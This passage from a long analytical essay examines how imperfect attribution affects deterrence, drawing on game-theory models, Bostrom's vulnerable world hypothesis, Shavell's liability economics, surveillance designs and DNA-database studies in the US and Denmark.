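Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely than before to be Israeli, so Iran is not sure enough who launched it to punish anyone. Saudi Arabia, no longer afraid of retaliation, attacks at every opportunity. Some of these attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence about attacks that look Israeli falls below 75 percent too. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia always attack.

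A more exact test for attacks that the defender already punishes can also backfire. Suppose North Korea is the only attacker and the United States is the defender. A suspicious signal from North Korean servers follows three quarters of attacks and also appears a quarter of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the signals. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it. But a signal without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have contained the code. The United States retaliates after only a third of those signals, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

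These examples show that better evidence can weaken deterrence, but not that it usually does. The first depends on Iran's confidence starting at 76 percent, barely above its threshold of 75 percent. Both also assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If the defender improves its evidence in secret, attackers behave as before and retaliation becomes more accurate. A government should probably ask whether any new detector also helps to tell suspects apart.

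### Committing in advance

The retaliation rule does not depend on *K*, the damage done by the attack, because the attack has already happened when the defender decides and punishment cannot undo it. The defender in the model is therefore no more willing to punish a catastrophic attack than a minor one, unless the greater damage also raises *y*, perhaps by making the public angrier.

A defender that could commit in advance would take *K* into account, since its choice would affect how many attacks happen. Governments can commit to some extent, for example by publishing a doctrine and penalizing commanders who depart from it. Baliga and colleagues prove that when the defender can commit, no attacker attacks more often, and the defender retaliates more after at least some signals. Commitment also removes the danger from better evidence, because a defender can promise to keep punishing as if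 it had never found the telltale code.

A defender that can commit to a retaliation policy in advance may do best by retaliating more after some signals and less after others. Another of their examples has one attacker and two signals. The strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one, and the weak signal is equally likely either way. Without commitment, the attacker attacks whenever it can and the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. With commitment, the defender retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong signal, which is just enough to discourage the attacker when it has little to gain. The weak signal is then much less likely to mean an attack, so the defender stops retaliating after it. This does not weaken deterrence, because attacking does not make the weak signal more likely.

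Baliga and colleagues reject a proposal by two American writers on cyberwar to hold governments responsible for every attack from their territory, because the location of a server is weak evidence of who attacked. They argue that a government should concentrate its threats on the adversaries it can most easily deter, who are not always the most aggressive. A threat is most effective against an attacker who is nearly indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and whose attacks are easy to attribute. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy focused on Russia and China, which may have been the wrong choice if these countries were going to attack anyway.

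Having a milder punishment available can also weaken deterrence. A defender that has only a severe response may use it when fairly sure of the culprit. If it also has a mild response, it will be tempted to use that whenever it has doubts, and attackers will expect this. Adding a harsher weapon always strengthens deterrence in the model, but Baliga and colleagues concede that the model leaves out some objections to the harshest weapons, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

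An alliance makes a commitment of this kind when it fixes and publishes its voting rule for retaliation. Aambø treats such a rule as a classifier that should separate real attacks from false alarms, and compares seven ways of weighting the votes of four allies. Across 14 sets of assumptions about how reliable the allies are, equal votes perform best on average and letting one ally decide alone performs worst, in one case worse than a coin flip. Aambø prefers a rule under which the alliance retaliates when at least two of the four allies vote for it. Excluding one case in which the votes were close to random, this rule leads on average to retaliation after 92 percent of real attacks and on 12 percent of occasions when there was no attack.

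Aambø chooses the number of votes required for retaliation that maximizes the rate of correct retaliation minus the rate of mistaken retaliation. Aambø doesn't make the connection, but for a single attacker this difference is the cutoff in the model of Baliga and colleagues, so the same voting rule also deters best. For the four allies in the earlier example, with their 80 and 10 percent chances of voting to retaliate, the cutoff is about 0.82 if three votes are required and 0.92 if two are.

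But under the two-vote rule, the coalition strikes an innocent state after about 5 percent of false alarms, 14 times as often as under the three-vote rule. Subtracting one rate from the other also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. At Aambø's average rates, a coalition retaliates after 92 percent of real attacks and on 12 percent of peaceful occasions. If there are 99 peaceful occasions for every real attack, about 93 percent of its retaliations will hit an innocent state. No government would accept that error rate for nuclear weapons, however well the rule deters.

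### Announcing strength without proving it

A commitment to punish deters attackers only if they know about it and believe it. A state can display its missiles, but revealing a cyberweapon tends to make it useless, since many rely on software flaws that the other side will fix once it learns of them. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, ask whether a defender can deter an attacker with words alone.

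Their model has one attacker and a defender whose capacity to retaliate is either high or low. Only the defender knows its capacity, and it announces that it is high or low. The defender gives up nothing to make this claim, and the attacker cannot check it. The attacker then decides whether to attack, and the defender sees imperfect evidence of an attack and decides whether to retaliate. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), explains why complete honesty cannot last. If attackers believed every claim of strength, weak defenders would also claim to be strong, and attackers could no longer learn anything from the claim.

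The announcement can still be informative if defenders are honest only some of the time. Welburn and colleagues find equilibria in which such announcements reduce attacks and leave the defender better off. They also find equilibria in which the defender benefits by luring the attacker into more attacks, which they call "anti-deterrence". When attacks are common, retaliation is less likely to hit an innocent party, and a defender can use its announcements to draw attacks when it is well prepared to respond.

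Anti-deterrence makes sense only when each attack does fairly little harm. The defender benefits from fewer mistakes and more successful retaliation, but neither could make up for another attack that kills thousands of people. For mass-casualty attacks, the useful result is the more modest one that unverifiable threats can deter a little.

### Accusing an attacker who may not care

Even a victim who knows the culprit's name may gain nothing by announcing it. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model a victim that must decide whether to accuse an attacker in public. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame. If it is, the accusation costs the attacker *l* and the victim gains *g*. If it isn't, the victim loses *C*, for instance by looking weak after an ultimatum it cannot enforce. Staying silent costs the victim *n*,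 mostly in public anger. (This *n* has nothing to do with the number of attackers above.) Let *v* be the chance, in the victim's estimation, that the attacker is vulnerable. An unsure victim should accuse if

*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

If *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1, the victim should accuse when *v* is above 50 percent. If public anger raises *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A government under public pressure will therefore accuse on weaker evidence.

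Edwards and colleagues apply this reasoning to Syria, which did not accuse Israel after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it had no response that would hurt Israel, and accusing Israel without retaliating would have revealed this weakness.

In this model, an attacker who is not vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's forensics are. A vulnerable attacker facing a victim that is too unsure to accuse it does not attack if *k* > *G*/*l*, where *G* is the gain from attacking and *k* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the victim knows enough to accuse it safely. This is the condition *p* × *C* > *G*, with *k* in place of *p* and *l* in place of *C*. Edwards and colleagues write that it is rarely beneficial for a victim to improve its attribution, which seems too strong given their own condition. If *G*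 is 2 and *l* is 10, the threshold is 20 percent, so raising *k* from 10 to 30 percent stops the attack.

They also identify two ways in which poor attribution can start a conflict. A country that is bad at identifying attackers will probably be attacked anyway, so it may decide it has little to lose by attacking first. An accident or a third party's attack can also set two peaceful countries against each other. If the victim blames an innocent country and retaliates, that country has to decide whether to hit back.

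### Systems that catch cheaters by design

All these defenders must rely on whatever evidence an attack leaves, but cryptographers can sometimes design a system so that cheating leaves proof. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell consider parties who want to compute something together without revealing their private data, as in an electronic auction with secret bids. Protocols that prevent all cheating are slow, and fast ones are safe only if everyone follows the rules. Aumann and Lindell propose designing for a "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught.

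Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. One party prepares two scrambled copies of the program that will do the computation. The other inspects one at random and uses the copy that is still sealed. If the first party tampered with one copy, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of them inspected, the chance is 90 percent. The two-copy version needs only about twice the work of the fast protocol in its simplest form.

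ε corresponds to the chance of punishment in the basic condition. If a cheater keeps the gain even when caught, an ε of 0.5 deters when the loss from being caught is more than twice the gain from cheating, and an ε of 0.9 deters when the loss is more than about 1.1 times the gain. The weaker forms of the guarantee let a cheater learn the secrets even when caught, so only punishment deters cheating. In the strongest form, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing, so the protocol also provides some denial.

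Aumann and Lindell also require that the protocol practically never accuse an honest party, since otherwise a real cheater could blame a malfunction. This rules out misidentification, so a cheater cannot shift the blame to another participant. The requirement is feasible because every participant has to join the protocol and send messages under its rules, whereas someone can release a pathogen without joining anything. The comparison is still useful for technologies that depend on a few suppliers, because those suppliers could require customers to leave records that would identify them later.

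### What the models leave out

Baliga and colleagues assume that *y* is never negative, so the defender in their model always wants to punish an attacker it is sure about. This lets them study attribution separately from the old question of whether a threat is credible. If punishing would leave the defender worse off, *y* is negative and the defender does nothing even when it is certain who attacked. This was the problem in Cold War Europe, and some analysts think it is the main problem in cyberspace too. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that cyber deterrence is "primarily a question of political resolve" rather than of technology. Where that is right, the models overstate the benefit of better evidence.

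The model can include undeterrable attackers, but nothing in it can stop them, because the cutoff can never be higher than 1, the cost of punishment. A few undeterrable attackers can also make others harder to deter by drawing suspicion away from them, unless the evidence distinguishes the two groups. If attacker 1 in the illustration attacks whenever it can, for example, an alarm is only 16 percent likely to be the work of attacker 2. Models with a single attacker cannot show this effect, including the one by Welburn and colleagues and the simulation in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*.

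The models also assume that the defender survives to weigh the evidence and retaliate, however large *K* is. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying the defender's ability to respond. If nobody else would punish the attacker, the chance of punishment after an attack in the illustration falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The chance of punishment when nobody attacks stays at 0.05, so the cutoff falls from 0.75 to 0.03. Even perfect evidence would raise it only to 0.1. Nuclear powers deal with this problem by hiding missiles in submarines. An epidemic that killed most of a population would leave no comparable reserve of investigators, courts and police, and an attacker who expected that outcome would have little reason to fear identification.

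## Can identification after an attack replace surveillance before it?

A few undeterrable attackers with a powerful enough weapon might ruin a civilization. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom concludes that some future technologies would require preventive surveillance of everyone, however good investigators become at finding attackers afterwards. Economists have studied a similar choice with lower stakes, between making people pay for accidents and regulating risky activities beforehand, and their results help show how far Bostrom's conclusion extends.

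### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a drawn ball back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Nuclear weapons were gray because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. A government could close physics departments, but somebody elsewhere would rediscover the method. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass would remain for a long time. Many cities would be destroyed by people acting from hatred, for extortion, or to see what would happen.

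Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Three features of the present world create the danger. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

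For weapons that anyone can make, Bostrom's remedy is preventive policing, in which a state monitors its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In an intensive version, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He gives the tag a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the danger of tyranny.

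### Why certain punishment might not be enough

In his single sentence on deterrence, Bostrom writes that deterring attackers makes good sense, but that for sufficiently destructive technologies the apocalyptic residual makes deterrence inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". In terms of the condition *p* × *C* > *G*, he means that *C* would be too small for some people even if *p* were 1.

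The logic is sound, but it assumes that some people cannot be deterred, that some of them get the weapon, and that a few successful attacks are enough for a catastrophe.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He gives no data for this, and his list of motives includes some that punishment might well affect. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money, and the prospect of life in prison may put off someone who is merely curious about what would happen. Certain punishment would therefore shrink the group he imagines attacking cities, but it probably wouldn't eliminate it, since some past attackers planned to die in their attacks.

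The number of undeterrable people who could make the weapon depends on how easy it is to make. Suppose one person in a million is undeterrable. If only 100,000 people have the skills, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them is undeterrable. If 30 million people have the skills, the expected number is 30. The 10 percent is probably too low, because undeterrable people may set out to learn the skills or recruit someone who has them. Bostrom notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also accepts that closer screening of laboratory staff could help for a few years, while a new technique is still difficult.

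The argument covers only weapons with which a few people can do enormous harm. Every country has murderers whom the threat of prison did not deter, and people tolerate this rather than require everyone to wear a camera. Bostrom also describes a much worse version of global warming, in which he thinks governments could hold polluters accountable afterwards, because emissions take time to accumulate and the world could tolerate a few polluters escaping.

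The same reasoning counts almost as strongly against surveillance. Suppose 8,000 undeterrable people each have a weapon that could destroy civilization. For civilization to have a 90 percent chance of surviving, governments would have to stop each person with a probability of about 99.9987 percent. At 99 percent, about 80 would get through. Bostrom specifies that preventive policing must be extremely reliable, but nobody has built a system that comes close to that reliability. If deterrence fails, something else is necessary, but it doesn't follow that surveillance would work.

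### Counting the attackers who remain

Suppose 100 people would carry out an attack if nothing stood in their way. If a threat of punishment deters 95 of them, 5 still carry out attacks. If surveillance stops 90 percent of attempts and there is no threat of punishment, an average of 10 attacks succeed. With both, 5 people try, and an average of 0.5 succeed if surveillance stops 90 percent of their attempts too. The table also shows the results for 100 times as many would-be attackers.

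| | Successful attacks, 100 would-be attackers | Successful attacks, 10,000 would-be attackers | Deaths in the larger population if each attack kills 10 | Deaths in the larger population if each attack kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Punishment only | 5 | 500 | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Surveillance only | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Both | 0.5 | 50 | 500 | 5 million |

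With these numbers, punishment alone does better than surveillance alone. Adding surveillance to punishment in the larger population prevents another 450 attacks. If each would have killed 10 people, that saves 4,500 lives, and a society might reasonably decide that this does not justify recording everything everyone does. If each would have killed 100,000, it saves 45 million lives, and few objections to surveillance would outweigh that. But the remaining attacks still kill 5 million people, so a society facing such a weapon would need something better than punishment and surveillance combined.

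If a single success could end civilization, the chance of at least one success matters more than the average number. With 100 would-be attackers and both measures in place, five people try and each has a 10 percent chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. With 10,000, 500 people try and at least one success is practically certain. To bring the risk down to 1 percent, surveillance would have to stop about 99.8 percent of attempts in the smaller population and 99.998 percent in the larger one.

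Nobody knows in advance how many successful attacks a new weapon would need to devastate civilization. Bostrom suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a number between 1 and 10 is about as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. He concludes that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. If there are 10,000 attackers, for example, halving their number helps only if devastation takes between 5,000 and 10,000 of them. On a logarithmic scale, this interval is log 2 / log 10,000, or 7.5 percent, of the range from 1 to 10,000.

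On the same assumption, punishment that deters 95 percent of 10,000 would-be attackers removes about 33 percent of the risk of devastation. Surveillance that stops 90 percent of them removes 25 percent, and the two together remove 58 percent.

The figure of 0.5 in the table could also be far off, because the two measures may not work independently. If surveillance would miss 10 of the 100 people, those 10 could include all five who were not deterred or none of them, so the number who succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 5. Someone who has prepared patiently for years may be harder to catch than a desperate person who tells friends about his plans. Surveillance can also strengthen deterrence, since a person who expects the police to stop the attack has less to gain from trying.

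Identification is still useful against undeterrable attackers who need to strike more than once. Police who identify a bomber after his first bombing can arrict him before the second, whether or not he fears prison. If each bomber would otherwise have struck ten times, arresting each one after his first attack prevents 90 percent of the bombings. Identification after an attack does not help against a weapon that the attacker needs to use only once.

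### What the economics of accidents suggests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability makes people pay for harm after they cause it, while regulation sets safety rules that apply whether or not any harm occurs. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in a law journal in 1984, identifies four considerations that determine which is better:

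- whether the government or private parties know more about the risk;
- whether the people responsible could pay for the harm;
- whether they might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each method costs to administer.

On this basis he suggests that liability should mainly control the risks of typical accidents, and that regulation should directly constrain activities with large hazards to health or the environment. Each consideration has a counterpart for deliberate attacks, although an attacker wants the harm and a careless factory owner does not.

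Shavell later argued, in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), that the less a government knows about an act's danger compared with the person acting, the more attractive it is to wait and punish afterward. If the state cannot tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, it may do better to punish people who brandish their guns than to stop everyone from carrying one. Biological equipment raises the same difficulty, because the same machines can make vaccines or weapons, and only the users know which they intend. This favors waiting, unless surveillance can reveal their intentions. The conclusion reverses when the government knows more than the person acting. For example, the threat of prison will not restrain a researcher who does not know that an experiment could start a pandemic.

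Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court says they owe. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000. Suppose an accident that does 1,000 of harm has a 10 percent chance of happening, and spending 20 on precautions would cut the chance to 5 percent. The precautions are worthwhile for society because they reduce expected harm by 50. But they reduce the expected loss of a person who owns 300 by only 15, so he does not take them.

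Prison raises the limit on punishment, since even a penniless person can lose his freedom, but doesn't remove it. Nobody can serve more than one lifetime, so someone who kills a million people may face the same maximum sentence as someone who kills one. This matters less for deterrence than it seems to, because the punishment has to outweigh the attacker's gain, not the victims' loss, and killing a million people may bring the attacker only a modest gain. The limit becomes a serious problem when attackers value the deaths themselves, because a more destructive weapon then raises *G* while *C* stays the same.

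Shavell's analysis also suggests an indirect way to reach attackers whom punishment does not deter. One of his remedies for judgment-proof offenders is to hold liable someone who has assets and some control over the offender, as an employer has over an employee. An attacker may not mind prison, but the owner of the company that sold him DNA or laboratory equipment probably does. If investigators can trace the materials and the law punishes suppliers who skipped their checks, the threat of punishment makes suppliers more likely to refuse the sale.

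How well liability deters depends on the rule. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they failed to take proper care. In the numerical example, the person who owns 300 can avoid an expected loss of 30 under a negligence rule by spending 20 on precautions, so he now takes them. A supplier that could never pay for a pandemic might likewise do proper checks if doing them removed its liability. Compulsory insurance could have the opposite effect. Shavell shows that if the insurer cannot observe how careful its customers are, those with full coverage will take no care. The supplier's checks are themselves preventive surveillance, though they cover only its customers and not the whole population.

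An anonymous attacker is like a defendant who escapes a lawsuit. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" interchangeably, although an offender who gets away is a different problem from one who cannot pay. The distinction matters for attacks too, because forensic research can help with attackers who hide but not with those who do not care whether they are identified.

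Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that enforcement after harm is inherently cheaper because investigators have far fewer cases to examine. If 1,000 laboratories have one serious accident a year between them, an investigator can examine one laboratory thoroughly, while a regulator has to inspect all 1,000. The lower cost is a good reason to wait if the accident would be a small fire, but not if it would be a pandemic.

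Besides intervening before an attack or responding after it, enforcers can punish a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) sorts methods of enforcement by when someone intervenes, who intervenes and what sanction they use. Shavell's 2003 chapter, which follows the outline of the 1993 paper, distinguishes intervention before an act, after the act regardless of harm, and after harm. Punishing the act itself can deter people whom a penalty for harm would not. Suppose an act has a 10 percent chance of causing harm and would benefit the person by 50. If the law punishes only actual harm, the threat deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose. If it always punishes the act, having 50 to lose is enough.

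The same holds for an attack that might not work. An attacker who would lose 400 by going to prison, and whose attack has one chance in ten of succeeding, faces an expected punishment of 40 if the law punishes only successful attacks and 400 if it punishes every attempt. This optimistically assumes that investigators find every attempt. Failed attacks and secret laboratories often have no victims to report them, so finding them takes inspections or sales records.

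Prevention also doesn't have to involve watching anyone. Shavell notes that a fence around a reservoir may be much cheaper than posting police to catch polluters. Locks on laboratories work the same way. For biology, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order and letting nobody else buy a synthesis machine. Such barriers are useless when the ingredients are already everywhere, as in his glass-and-battery example.

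*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators do not know enough about the risks, and people who cause harm may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay, so each method makes up for some of the other's failures. The table of attackers also supports using both methods, but it counts only attacks and deaths, and leaves out lost privacy and the chance that a government abuses its power.

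### Records that somebody must keep beforehand

Investigating an attack afterwards still requires collecting information beforehand. The writer David Brin recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy* that investigators caught the Boston Marathon bombers quickly thanks to many cameras, nearly all privately owned. Those cameras had to be recording passers-by before anyone knew there would be an attack.

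Investigating a slow attack also requires records that last. If shops delete their footage after 30 days and doctors take 45 days to realize that an outbreak was deliberate, the video of the release will be gone. Purchase records may need to last even longer, since the attacker may have ordered the equipment two years earlier. Bostrom warns that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, which is too little time to build a surveillance system. A government that relies on investigation has a similar problem, because after an attack it cannot record what happened before it.

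The two kinds of monitoring can therefore use much of the same information. They differ more in when somebody reads it.

| | Preventive surveillance | Retrospective investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What someone collects | Current information detailed enough to reveal preparations | Evidence from the attack, plus stored records such as sales, laboratory logs and video |
| When someone reads it | Continuously, or whenever software raises an alert | After an attack |
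| Whom it affects | Everyone under observation | Everyone in the records, but mainly people whom the evidence makes suspects |
| How errors fall on innocent people | Many people face questioning, restrictions or detention over attacks they never planned | Fewer people become suspects, but a wrongful conviction can cost someone decades in prison |

Errors are a particular problem for preventive surveillance because so few people are planning attacks. In a country of 300 million people with 300 plotters, software that flags 90 percent of the plotters and only one in a thousand of everyone else would flag 270 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, more than 1,100 for every plotter flagged. Phoning them all might be acceptable, but locking them all up would be monstrous. Still, Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities the public might well support imprisoning a hundred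 innocent people for every genuine plotter, or 30,000 in this example.

Retrospective investigation has a version of this problem. Suppose investigators find a trace at the scene that has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given innocent person. If they search records of all 300 million people, they should expect about 300 false matches. If laboratory logs first narrow the search to 1,000 people, the expected number of false matches is 0.001. Good records can thus protect innocent people from misidentification, and a person's location history may clear him.

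A government could change a rule that records may be read only after an attack. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities may activate only with a warrant. Sanchez warns that even if the authorities respected the law for many years, the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Stored records are in one way more dangerous than live surveillance that keeps nothing, because they would let a new government look up whom people met ten years before it took power.

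### Letting everyone watch

Brin (1998), in *The Transparent Society*, accepts that cameras will spread and argues that citizens should be able to watch the people who watch them. Under this "reciprocal transparency", police could see what citizens do, and citizens could see what the police do with that knowledge. On *David Brin's transparency page*, he asks whether what a government knows about people matters more than what it might do to them. He argues that a society can keep both its freedom and its safety if citizens can expose abuses.

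Brin's proposal would leave plenty of evidence for attribution, much of it outside the government's control, so officials would find it harder to hide records or invent a culprit. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) objects that the proposal ignores differences in power. As he describes the argument for it, you can't use my secrets against me because I know yours too. But equal knowledge does not give people equal power. A police officer who reads a citizen's messages can arrest the citizen, but a citizen who reads the officer's messages has no such power.

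*In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin's response to Schneier's essay, argues that markets, science and democracy all flourish in proportion to how much their participants know, and fail when secrecy keeps them from knowing enough. That is a good argument for openness, but it only partly answers the objection. Footage of an officer's misconduct restrains the officer if a court or an employer will act on it. Where the ruling party controls the courts, mutual transparency may give the party more information about its opponents.

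Openness also creates a risk with dangerous technologies that it doesn't create with police misconduct. If everyone can look inside a laboratory that studies lethal pathogens, so can someone who wants to copy its work. Mutual transparency can stop attackers who can't be deterred only if somebody notices their preparations in time, and then neighbors are doing the preventive surveillance.

### Monitoring that reveals less

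Another approach limits what the watchers can see. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before a surveillance system operates, and each decision-maker receives only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. The system might blur faces and reveal them only for an investigation. In one variant, software that detects something suspicious sends an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities see who is in it only if at least 10 of them vote for further investigation.

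A similar design could protect an archive. Suppose the records are encrypted and five institutions each hold part of the key. If each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an abusive request, and they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 1 in 100,000. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a proper request, requiring all five would block 23 percent of proper requests. If any three can unlock the archive, about 0.1 percent of proper requests fail, but the chance that an abusive one succeeds rises to nearly 1 percent.

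The strongest objection is that the institutions may not stay independent. A government that appoints the heads of all five can open the archive whenever it likes, despite the encryption. Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but he acknowledges that people could subvert it while building it, or that flaws could appear only after it had run normally for a while. Even a system that worked as intended might lead others to build ones without the same safeguards. He replies that a careful project started in calm times could prevent a worse one started in a crisis. He may be right, but the safeguards would also have to survive a crisis, when a frightened public is most likely to want them removed.

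## Experiments on detection, doubt and punishment

The argument so far assumes that people attack less when they expect investigators to identify them. Economists have tested this by studying laws that suddenly made some ordinary criminals much easier to identify. Other researchers have paid students to play games in which they could punish each other on unreliable evidence.

### DNA databases in seven American states

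A DNA database lets police compare a trace from a crime scene with the profiles of people they already know. It can't keep a burglar out of a house, so if it reduces burglary, it must be because burglars fear identification or because police have already locked some of them up.

In *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, Doleac (2017) compared men released from prison shortly before and shortly after their state extended its DNA database to new kinds of offenders. Those released after the extension were much more likely to have to give a sample, but the two groups were otherwise very similar. Comparing people in a database with people outside it would have been misleading, because the law singles out people who are more likely to offend again. Doleac followed about 50,000 men convicted of serious violent crimes and 35,000 convicted of serious property crimes, all released within a year of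 an extension.

Violent offenders released after an extension were 1.9 percentage points less likely to receive a new conviction within five years than those released before it. The extensions had required samples from only 42 more men in every 100, so the effect on those men was about 1.9 / 0.42, or 4.5 points, a 17 percent reduction from the earlier rate of 27 percent. For property offenders the reduction was only 6 percent, and when Doleac controlled for the month of release, it fell to 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

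A database reduces new convictions by deterring some men from offending, but it also increases them by helping police catch those who do offend. Doleac's data on individuals cannot separate these effects, so the 17 percent probably understates deterrence. An earlier version of the work, Doleac (2012), instead found that violent offenders in the databases were more likely to return to prison than similar men outside them, which suggested that better detection outweighed deterrence. The published paper uses more careful tests, but its result deserves some caution because the direction changed between versions.

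Imprisonment cannot explain the fall in reconviction, because a man whom police catch and lock up for a new crime counts as reconvicted. It might explain part of Doleac's state-level result. She estimates that the growth of the average state's database between 2000 and 2010 cut violent crime by 7 to 45 percent. She credits deterrence more than imprisonment, because larger databases did not significantly raise the chance that a reported crime led to an arrest. This inference is fairly weak, because if the databases had helped imprison the most easily caught criminals, the remaining crimes would have been harder to solve and the arrest rate could have stayed flat.

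### Denmark's larger register

Danish records show when each crime happened and when police charged someone with it. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø used these dates to measure deterrence and detection separately.

Until May 2005, Danish police could add suspects to the DNA database only in the most serious cases, and only if DNA was essential to the investigation. A reform then let them add anyone charged with an offense that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, such as burglary or simple assault. Police were short-staffed over the summer, so the change did not take hold until October. The share of charged men who entered the database rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October. Anker and colleagues studied 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, comparing those charged in the two years before that summer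 with those charged in the two years after it.

Registration lowered the chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent of the pre-reform rate of 15.3 percent. The gap narrowed to 4.7 points after three years, perhaps partly because men in the comparison group entered the database when police charged them again.

To isolate deterrence, Anker and colleagues looked at how quickly police filed each new charge. The forensic laboratory usually needed up to four weeks to process a sample, so a charge within three weeks of the crime almost certainly did not come from a database match. If registered men received fewer of these quick charges, they must have been committing fewer crimes. Convictions that began with a quick charge fell by 43 percent, while those that began with a slower one hardly changed because new database matches made up for the drop in crime.

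The difference between quick and slow charges also shows how much better the police became at solving crimes. Anker and colleagues estimate that an unregistered man would have committed 1.63 crimes over three years, and that registration prevented 0.52 of them, or 32 percent. Registration also led to 0.077 more detections per man. Spread over 1.63 crimes, this raises the chance of being caught for any one crime from about 40 to 45 percent, an increase of 12 percent. Dividing 32 by 12 gives their main result, that a 1 percent increase in the chance of being caught reduces crime by about 2.7 percent.

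That figure may be a little too high. The additional detections could come only from crimes that registered men still committed, about 1.11 per man. On this basis, the chance of being caught rose by 17 percent, and crime fell by about 1.8 percent for each 1 percent increase in that chance. By either estimate, crime fell proportionally more than detection rose.

Anker and colleagues also checked other explanations. The effect became slightly larger when they accounted for the time each man spent in prison, whereas it should have shrunk if prison were the cause. Matches between offenders and crime scenes increased sharply after the reform, and reported crime fell by about 5 percent, which is evidence against the idea that men had learned to leave less DNA behind. Younger registered men also spent more time in education, and older ones worked about four months more over the next four years,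 changes that have nothing to do with hiding evidence.

Deterrence reduced reoffending by a larger proportion among first-time offenders than among habitual offenders, who might be expected to respond more because they know from experience how the police operate. In percentage points, the reduction was slightly larger for men with earlier charges, at 6.8 against 4.8 for men on their first charge. But so few first-time offenders would have offended again that 4.8 points was a 71 percent reduction for them, compared with 30 percent for men with earlier charges.

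### Certainty and severity

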